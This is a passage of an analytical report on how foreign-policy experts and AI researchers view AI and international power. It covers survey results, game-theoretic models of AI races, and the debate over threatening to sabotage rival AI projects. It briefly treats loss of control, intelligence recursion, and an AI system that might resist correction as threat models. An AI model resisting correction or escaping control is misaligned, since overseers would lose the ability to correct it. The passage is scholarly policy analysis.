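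In the survey described in Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 232 respondents gave a profession. Of these, 28% worked in international relations or security studies, 17% in AI or computer science research, and 13% for governments or multilateral organisations. Most respondents (84%) lived in North America, 41% were at least 65 years old, and 1% were under 35.

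The main question was how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Respondents moved a slider between "highly concentrated", meaning two or three actors, and "widely distributed", meaning dozens. They split almost evenly, with 46% on the concentrated side and 54% on the distributed side. Brandt and Segal describe these groups as expecting two to three actors and dozens of actors, although those descriptions strictly apply only to the ends of the slider. The two groups do disagree, though, since only 10% of respondents placed themselves near the middle.

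The disagreement is also partly between generations. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, as did 53% of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32% of those aged 65 or over. About 57% of all respondents between 35 and 64 expected concentration, so the headline result would have been reversed if CFR had heard from fewer people aged 65 or over. The published figures don't show whether the younger respondents know more about AI or simply follow different news.

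In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest a technical reason for the split. Some respondents may expect AI to keep improving mainly through larger models, more data and more computing power, which would keep it too expensive for all but a few developers. Others may expect new algorithms or chips to make frontier AI cheap. This explanation is plausible but untested, because CFR did not ask respondents for their reasons on this point.

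Foreign-policy experts disagree about how many developers can reach the frontier, a question AI researchers are better placed to answer. The answer matters for both communities' theories. A decisive strategic advantage is easier to imagine if only two or three developers can get there. If dozens can, a leader has many more rivals to hold off, but a safety agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the developers who could cause an accident. (CFR called this spread "diffusion", but the diffusion argument described earlier is about how quickly armies use AI, which could still be slow even if dozens of countries built their own models.)

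CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, gave respondents much less opportunity to address the AI researchers' main concern. It had no question about AGI, superintelligence or AI that speeds up its own development, though respondents could mention these in a free-text box. One question covered "a serious AI-related accident", but the only mention of human control was in an answer option about autonomous weapons. Respondents who expect superintelligence by 2035 could therefore have given the same answers to every question as those who expect only slight improvements in AI.

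### How much foreign-policy experts know about AI

CFR also asked respondents to rate their own familiarity with each field, from 1 (limited) to 5 (deep expertise).

| Self-rating | Technical development of AI | International relations or global governance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 36% |
| 4 | 28% | 37% |
| 3 | 34% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 6% |
| 1 | 8% | 1% |

Among respondents, 39% rated their familiarity with AI's technical development at 4 or 5, the two highest ratings, and 73% did so for international relations. The 39% figure probably overstates how familiar the foreign-policy experts considered themselves with AI, because it includes AI and computer science researchers, who made up 17% of those who gave a profession. If all of those researchers rated themselves 4 or 5, only about a quarter of the other respondents did.

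Self-ratings measure confidence more than knowledge. More than half of respondents (55%) used large language models every day at work, and regular use can make people feel familiar with a technology without having studied how it works. A short factual test on how developers train and evaluate models would have given better evidence of what respondents knew.

Respondents to the IST survey were harsher about their colleagues. When IST asked about the biggest gap in the national-security community's understanding of AI, the most common answers were about how fast AI is progressing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. Others complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", which they said left the government dependent on what AI companies chose to tell it. Several wanted the government to be able to test AI systems itself.

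The question presupposed a gap, so complaints were to be expected, and AI specialists have some interest in saying that everyone else understands too little about AI. The respondents also disagreed about which mistakes their colleagues were making. One thought that leaders overestimated current AI and underestimated how hard it is to integrate into military equipment, which is close to the diffusion argument. Another complained that leaders' focus on risk had held back innovation. Both could be right about different officials, but they would give those officials opposite advice.

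The forecasts offer slight evidence about respondents' forecasting skill. IST asked each person for the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI would have arrived. The dates must come in that order, since the chance that AGI has already arrived cannot fall over time. Two people gave theirs in reverse, probably because they misread the labels, and another 17 gave dates that were in neither order. These errors are little evidence of what respondents know about AI, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the exact year of the median forecast.

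### What nobody has asked IR scholars

None of these surveys was designed to represent academic IR scholars, who wrote most of the literature that neglects AGI. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary is much better placed to represent them because it tries to contact every IR scholar in the United States. In March 2026 it contacted 6,088 of them, and 949 replied.

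*TRIP Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers a poll of IR scholars about the war with Iran. The researchers asked whether the war would encourage nuclear proliferation or a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but nothing about AI. The introductions to *Snap Poll 19 Report* (July 2024), *Snap Poll 21 Report* (October 2024), *Snap Poll 22 Report* (May 2025) and *Snap Poll 23 Report* (June 2025) don't list AI among the polls' subjects either, although the May 2025 poll covered "a range of global affairs topics". These short polls usually follow the news, so the omission doesn't prove that IR scholars are uninterested in AI. But the polls provide no figure for how many of them expect AGI, and the evidence that they are sceptical still comes from what a few of them have written.

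AI researchers who read only realists on the inevitability of great-power rivalry are learning a minority view among IR scholars. In the March poll, only 16% of the scholars described their approach as realist. Another 17% chose constructivism, which emphasises how ideas and identities shape what states want, and 39% said they used none of the field's main schools.

### What surveys ask AI researchers

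The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. In 2023, Katja Grace, who hosted the reading group on Bostrom's book, and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The sample is much broader than the AI safety community, since most people who publish on AI don't work on severe risks.

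*AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, an article on the trade news site PYMNTS, lists authoritarian misuse among the researchers' leading concerns. Economic inequality came close behind, with 71% warning that AI could widen global disparities. Both concerns are political, but they are about how governments treat their own people and how wealth is distributed rather than deterrence, alliances or war, so they can't be compared with what the security officials said about escalation.

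Another result does bear on relations between states, and an arms-control expert would find it more useful than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. According to PYMNTS, only 5% of the researchers expected the leading models of 2028 to explain their reasoning honestly and in a way people could follow. If the models cannot do this, inspectors verifying an AI treaty could not rely on a system's answers about what its developers had trained it to do.

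Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a different survey, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 AI experts named national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks over the next five years. But treating national security as a sector, like health or finance, leaves out the interaction between governments that international relations scholars study.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from panels of experts, advised IST on its questions. Mauro reports that Bridget Williams of the institute, who co-wrote the IST report, said at the launch event that the institute had found national-security officials very difficult to reach in the past. The institute's earlier forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what those officials think.

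### Why AGI dates from different surveys don't compare

The gap between the security officials' AGI forecast in IST's report (2032) and the AI researchers' forecast (2047) may reflect when each group was asked. The researchers answered in 2023, and the officials answered in 2026, after three years of rapid progress. Several officials told IST that their forecasts had shortened over the previous few months. The gap is therefore weak evidence that security officials take AGI more seriously than the people who build AI.

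The two surveys also asked different questions. IST asked for a best guess at the year AGI would arrive, while the Atlantic Council asked whether it would exist by a deadline. Someone who thinks AGI has a 55% chance of arriving by 2036 and someone who is practically certain it will would both answer yes to the Atlantic Council, but they might give IST dates many years apart.

IST and the Atlantic Council defined AGI in much the same way in their surveys, but 80% of IST's respondents expected it by 2035, compared with 58% of the Atlantic Council's by 2036. The difference might be due to the extra half-year of news before the IST survey or to the large number of AI specialists IST recruited. Without people who took part in both surveys, there is no way to tell which.

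Different definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but one of the two forecasts they cite is for the first "weakly general" AI system. Their own question was about human-level ability in all domains, which is much more demanding. Similar dates for such different events would mean that the officials expect faster progress than the forecasters do.

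### Belief, knowledge or priorities

Most of the practitioners who answered these surveys expect AGI within about ten years, and many see a serious chance of losing control of AI, so disbelief in AGI is not the main obstacle to engagement among them. They differ more clearly from AI safety researchers in their priorities, perhaps because they have spent their careers studying adversaries and think first about what an adversary could do with a new tool. Asked to rank the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of IST's respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, the same share that included security flaws in those systems.

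Their policy preferences are closer to those of the AI safety community than this ranking suggests. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination that most worries AI safety researchers. Sixty-one percent favoured arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed it. However, they don't expect much from international agreements. When they rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, they put international coordination last, behind measures such as testing models before release.

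Survey questions also reflect the priorities of the organisations that write them. More than half of IST's respondents (54%) thought that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% thought it would reduce it and 27% were unsure. Some may have been thinking of a security dilemma, others of faster weapons or of a race in which both sides neglect safety, but their answers do not show which. Among the 42 people who answered a separate set of questions on nuclear weapons, 76% expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability. None of IST's 58 findings covers how a nuclear-armed government would react if its rival were about to build AGI, which is where the two communities' ideas meet.

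In the IST survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Jervis on the security dilemma and say that the balance between attack and defence shaped several of their questions. In the specialist sections, 57% of the cybersecurity group expected AI to favour attackers, and 52% of the chemical and biological weapons group thought it favoured offence. Jervis's argument also depends on whether governments can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state this condition too, but their findings don't cover it, which is a missed opportunity. The survey therefore falls just short of the third grade on the scale of engagement.

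The difference in priorities may still come from a lack of knowledge. An official who has never considered why an AI system might resist correction will tend to rank that danger below the threat from a hostile state, whether or not that ranking is right. The surveys can't show whether this is the reason, because they asked people what they thought of their own or their colleagues' knowledge and didn't test it.

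CFR already has the data for a first direct comparison. Based on the percentages in its results, about 65 specialists in international relations or security and about 39 AI or computer science researchers answered the same questionnaire, which let them rate their own knowledge of both fields. CFR asked about respondents' backgrounds partly to allow "breakdowns by expert community", but Brandt and Segal compare age groups rather than professions. The two professional groups are small, and AI researchers who answer emails from a foreign-policy council probably know more about international relations than most of their colleagues. If even these researchers disagreed sharply with the security specialists about how AI will affect US-China relations, the wider communities would probably disagree even more.

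## Formal models of an AI race

Researchers can survey officials about deterrence and loss of control separately, without asking how one affects the other. A formal model has to connect them. It specifies who the players are, what each can do and know, and how much each outcome is worth to them, and researchers then work out what rational players would do. The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions, but anyone can change an assumption and see how the conclusions change.

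Most models of an AI race are about whether a state should race regardless of what its rival does. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the popular argument that it should, which is that we would like to stop, but if we don't build AGI, China will.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races and succeeds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and one succeeds, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected payoff for each is 5. If there is a catastrophe, such as loss of control, each state loses 20.

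If a lone racer causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The table gives the expected payoffs for this case and for a more dangerous technology.

| | Risk 10% if one races, 20% if both do | Risk 30% if one races, 40% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | Racer 7, other −2 | Racer 1, other −6 |
| Both race | 0 each | −5 each |

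At the lower risk, each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (7 rather than 6) or races (0 rather than −2). Both therefore race and get 0, though each would get 6 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two prisoners who each gain by betraying the other but would both do better if neither did.

At the higher risk, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (a payoff of 6 rather than 1) and race if it expects its rival to race (−5 rather than −6). This is a stag hunt, the situation of Rousseau's hunters in Jervis's article. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither state gains by changing course alone.

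Once a lone racer's risk p passes about 13%, the point at which 10(1 − p) − 20p = 6, both states would want to keep a promise to hold back if they trusted each other, even though neither has become friendlier.

The risk also determines how much states need to trust each other. If the risk is 15% when one state races and 25% when both do, a state should hold back only if it is at least 78% confident that its rival will too. If the risks are 30% and 40%, about 17% confidence is enough. Estimating the risk is a job for AI researchers, while IR scholars study how rival states come to trust each other and why they often fail to.

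### Where the risk comes from

The example treats the risks as fixed, but in a real race they would depend on how careful the racers chose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centers its model on that choice, and most later models build on this one.

The players are development teams, each with a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

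Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about themselves | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Enmity and extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, a spy who reveals that the race is close could also make a disaster more likely. A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. But a strong team that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions too, and in a dead heat the winner takes none.

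Armstrong and colleagues call the competition between AI teams an arms race and recommend building trust between nations, but none of the seven works they cite comes from international relations. The teams in their model can't bargain, make threats or inspect each other's work. The paper is at the second grade of engagement because it uses the term "arms race" without the theory behind it.

### What political scientists added

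Ten years later, the model reached international-relations readers when the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The paper replaced the teams with two states and made the outcome partly a matter of chance. The highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, but here a parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6.

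They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting precautions raises a state's chance of winning by more. They also found that whether Armstrong's warning about information holds depends on how decisive the race is. When states can see each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and take more risks. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In their main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when m passes 6.

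Washington and Beijing would therefore need to know how decisive the AI race is before they could judge whether to reveal their progress. How decisive it is is largely a technical question. If a fast intelligence explosion would turn a lead of a few weeks into dominance, m is high and openness could be harmful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own satellite programme. Soviet leaders also boasted about their missiles without proving that they had them. The Americans thought they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases fit the model but hardly test it, since there is only one for each combination of information and gap. They are also better evidence that governments hurried than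 that anyone accepted a higher risk of a shared accident.

The article reaches the third grade of engagement. It takes a model from AI safety and finds the condition on which the model's oddest result depends. It also explains that it doesn't use Fearon's bargaining model because a sudden jump in power makes it unrealistic to treat the outcome as shares of a prize. The article provides no evidence of the fourth grade, because it corrects other people's conclusions rather than its authors' own.

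*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds time to earlier models of the race. Two states can see how much each knows about a technology, and their knowledge grows by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

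One result relevant to AI safety is that making a technology safer can raise the overall risk, because states then deploy powerful versions that they would not otherwise deploy. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*'s other main result is that a state that is behind will cut corners on safety if it is capable and badly wants to win. If it is weak, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, it won't use a risky technology until it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's result for known capabilities. If this applies to AI, an American policy that keeps China slightly behind could give China the strongest incentive to take risks.

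Stafford and colleagues also reach the third grade on accidents, because they work out when haste makes accidents more likely. They don't do the same for loss of control. In their model, a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can no longer cause a disaster, whereas many AI safety researchers fear that control gets harder as systems become more capable.

A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, describes a possible bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries accept limits in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

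### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the usual reasons for racing to argue against it. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race invites a preemptive attack. They also argue that a system strong enough to defeat a great power would threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and that whoever did control it could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

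They write that both states would prefer restraint if the chance of these disasters were merely "non-negligible". In the worked example, however, a 10% risk still left a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion depends more on what states want than on the size of the risk. A state that wants only security gains no more from winning alone than from mutual restraint. If winning alone is worth 6 instead of 10, a lone racer expects only 3.4, and the low-risk game becomes a stag hunt with no change in the risk. But 10 is the better value for a state that believes only dominance can make it safe. Realists have long disagreed about which kind of state is typical, and knowing more about AI won't settle that.

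Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, give a general condition for the change of game. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

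(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the dividing line is a cost of 3.

Under the formula, governments could change the game without any new evidence of danger by promising the loser a larger share of the benefits, which raises B. In a version of the model with repeated decisions, cooperation is also easier if AGI is likely to take a long time and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Abraham and colleagues mention Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive capabilities, but their model doesn't represent it, so their use of IR stays at the second grade. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, also adds shared catastrophic risks to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

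*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, makes the most ambitious claim for restraint. It examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In the paper's model, a state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. The main variable is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the benefit of a safe win.

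When two equally capable states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in the model's notation), the formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, they face a stag hunt. If one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the other tries to overtake it.

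The 15% is less reliable than it looks, because Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes, not the extra danger from a race between states. They also assume that a pause removes the whole risk. If both states pause in their model, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. Few AI safety researchers would promise that, and a pause that only reduced the risk would be worth less. Roussel and colleagues say that diplomatic trust determines the outcome of the stag hunt, but they don't model how states acquire it, so this too is second-grade engagement.

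### Why mutual assurance is hard

Katzke and Futerman make the fullest use of IR on this point. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is rare: inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and the technology runs through the whole economy. (Both later contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.)

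AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres visible by satellite and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system with less computing power or across many sites. This is engagement of the third grade, since they ask whether the theory's conditions hold. Their answer seems optimistic, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its owner is training there.

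They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because neither side in a stag hunt wants to cheat. With their illustrative payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. But that assumes both governments agree about the risks. If one believes the low risks in the worked example and the other believes the high ones, both will race. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried government knows this and races too, even though it considers the race disastrous, because it expects a payoff of −5 from racing and −6 from holding back.

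The worried government will also struggle to change its rival's mind, because it would issue the same warnings if the danger were small and it only wanted the rival to slow down. This is Fearon's problem of private information and bluffing. Experiments that scientists in both countries could repeat would be more convincing. AI researchers would have to design those experiments, but they might not see the need without the IR argument about why a sincere warning can fail.

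### Objections and replies

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states are not single actors, and that a governing party facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. They leave this problem to future work, so it isn't clear whether domestic politics would make a moratorium more or less likely.

Companies also do most of the racing. Abraham and colleagues address this by assuming that governments guide their companies and can always speed them up by moving resources away from safety. The teams in Armstrong's model can represent companies directly, and his results suggest that a model with only two players may understate the danger. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to reduce the danger if American companies kept racing each other.

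Another objection is that the payoffs are guesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a table of payoffs to set out the prisoner's dilemma they dispute, and caution that only the order of the numbers matters much. The order is enough to identify the game, but how much trust states need also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, and ranged from 78% to 17% within the same stag hunt. The 13% threshold depends on them too, and would fall to about 2% if the loss from a catastrophe were 200 instead of 20. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how bad it would be.

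Leaders may not believe that superintelligence is risky. Katzke and Futerman answer that a leader who doesn't take superintelligence seriously has no reason to race for it. But a leader can easily believe in its power and not in its danger. Katzke and Futerman reply that progress fast enough to overwhelm a nuclear power would also be the hardest to control. This gives leaders a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that they will.

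From an IR scholar's point of view, the most serious gap in the basic versions of these models is that no state can attack its rival's project. War appears at most as part of the harm racing causes, although Fearon's theory implies that a state facing a large enough shift in power would consider going to war. A state that could threaten sabotage or attack would have a third option besides racing and holding back, and its rival would have to consider that before deciding to race.

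## The debate over AGI, nuclear deterrence and preventive attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that AI powers could keep the peace, and stop one another from dominating the world through AI, by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, an option that the basic race models leave out. In one of the most direct exchanges between the two communities, political scientists at RAND published a response the month the paper came out, AI policy analysts followed in April, and Hendrycks answered both in September.

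### The case for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues start from anarchy, as many IR scholars do. They argue that a state's bid for dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the winner's AI might invent overwhelming weapons. Some would give the winner what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. For example, a cyberweapon could destroy a rival's infrastructure but leave its nuclear missiles in place. Other weapons would create a "strategic monopoly" by negating nuclear deterrence, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher.

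If the bid fails, the developer loses control of its AI, which endangers everyone else too. Hendrycks and colleagues think either outcome could come from an "intelligence recursion", their name for AI systems doing AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, even with the best safeguards available.

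They also fear that government officials who thought defeat was worse than catastrophe might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. During the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set a far lower limit of three in a million.

Rivals could stop such a project in several ways, from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.) Developers could protect themselves better, but that would take time and money they need for the race.

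The threat of sabotage should therefore deter the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD) between nuclear powers that can both retaliate. They believe MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests the threat alone might deter a project.

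They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They also reject a national project to win the race, like the one the US-China commission recommended, because satellites would easily spot its headquarters and China would not wait passively for the result.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Sabotage of AI projects (MAIM) |
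|---|---|---|
| What each side wants to prevent | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for dominance through AI |
| When it responds | After the attack begins | Before the bid succeeds |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Stops or delays the project |

Hendrycks and Khoja later described the comparison with MAD as a teaching aid and said the argument for MAIM depends on the particular features of AI. Critics had taken the comparison more seriously.

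### Whether a lead would endanger anyone

The most detailed criticism came from the AI policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They doubted that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest. They argued that capabilities might keep improving gradually, and put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. China might also steal the files that contain a trained model, or protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate.

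Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of a few months into an overwhelming one. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Counting spying as sabotage makes the theory harder to test, because governments have always spied on each other and will seem to confirm it whatever they think about superintelligence.

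As with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, much depends on how fast AI advances. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both expect AI to speed up AI research. These quotations are good evidence that the companies are planning for this, but weaker evidence that it will happen. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle how much risk of war a government should accept in the meantime.

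### Seeing a project and stopping it

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. One problem is that MAIM has no red line as unmistakable as a missile launch. AI improves in small steps, and perhaps no single step would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the line. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years, and that states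 could agree on earlier lines if it proved faster.

But a recursion may not have a clear beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as *fully* autonomous research, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to find out how much of a laboratory's research people still do. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of the feedback loop are arguably visible already, because AI agents do so much of the programming in AI development. If people's share of the work shrinks from half to a tenth and then to nothing, a rival could wait too long or strike too early.

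In RAND's response, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worried particularly about early strikes. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a project that was not close to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide a project or spread its training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race, not on MAIM. They expect inspections to reduce the danger, and they think governments will agree to inspections only if they feel threatened.

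Even a successful attack may not end a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only has to delay destabilising projects for some years, until governments can create a more reliable system. This is a reasonable aim, but it is much less than the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name.

### Whether the threat would deter

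The RAND analysts objected that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI project, because a state that goes ahead and is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives up.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, a project costs 4, and sabotage stops nine projects out of ten. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6, so the state tries. If failure also brought an extra loss of 10, the expected gain would be 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, and the state would give up. When the prize is this large, sabotage that only breaks machines has to work almost every time to deter a state.

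Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rivals would escalate step by step, which would impose the extra loss. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal how determined it was. They doubt that any state would continue under these conditions. But they also say that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but it is much less effective as a warning. If a training run fails mysteriously, its developers may suspect an accident or the wrong country, and they won't learn what to stop doing.

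Escalation is also dangerous for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if that threat protects the American power grid from Chinese hackers, it might protect American data centres too. MAIM would then work only if Chinese leaders feared superintelligence more than the nuclear threat that, on this account, has restrained them so far.

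Past cases give little guidance. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do now.

### Why AGI may not end nuclear deterrence

In September 2025, Kreps and colleagues widened the argument in five papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In the most sceptical paper, Fearon denies that AGI would let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence.

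Fearon thinks people misunderstand what nuclear weapons changed, which is that a state that has them can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but no great power can safely invade it. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. In his view, faster economic growth or better drones would not change that.

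To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Many things must go right in a first strike, and nobody can rehearse it. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each attempt is independent, it has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Defence is at least as hard. The rival can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices across the border as traffickers smuggle drugs.

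The obvious objection is that superintelligence might defeat every countermeasure people can think of. Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon discusses this kind of argument under the heading "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He writes that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

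He then argues that some limits hold for any intelligence. If a general chooses a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, a superintelligence cannot know the result in advance, because it lacks the information. He also cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be too complex for any computer.

These limits answer much of the objection, but not all of it. The submarine calculation assumes independent attempts, but a discovery that made the oceans transparent would expose all ten submarines at once. Fearon responds that states could vary their weapons and hiding places, for example by moving some submarines to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal and hiding other weapons on land. He acknowledges that he has no answer if AGI can control people's minds.

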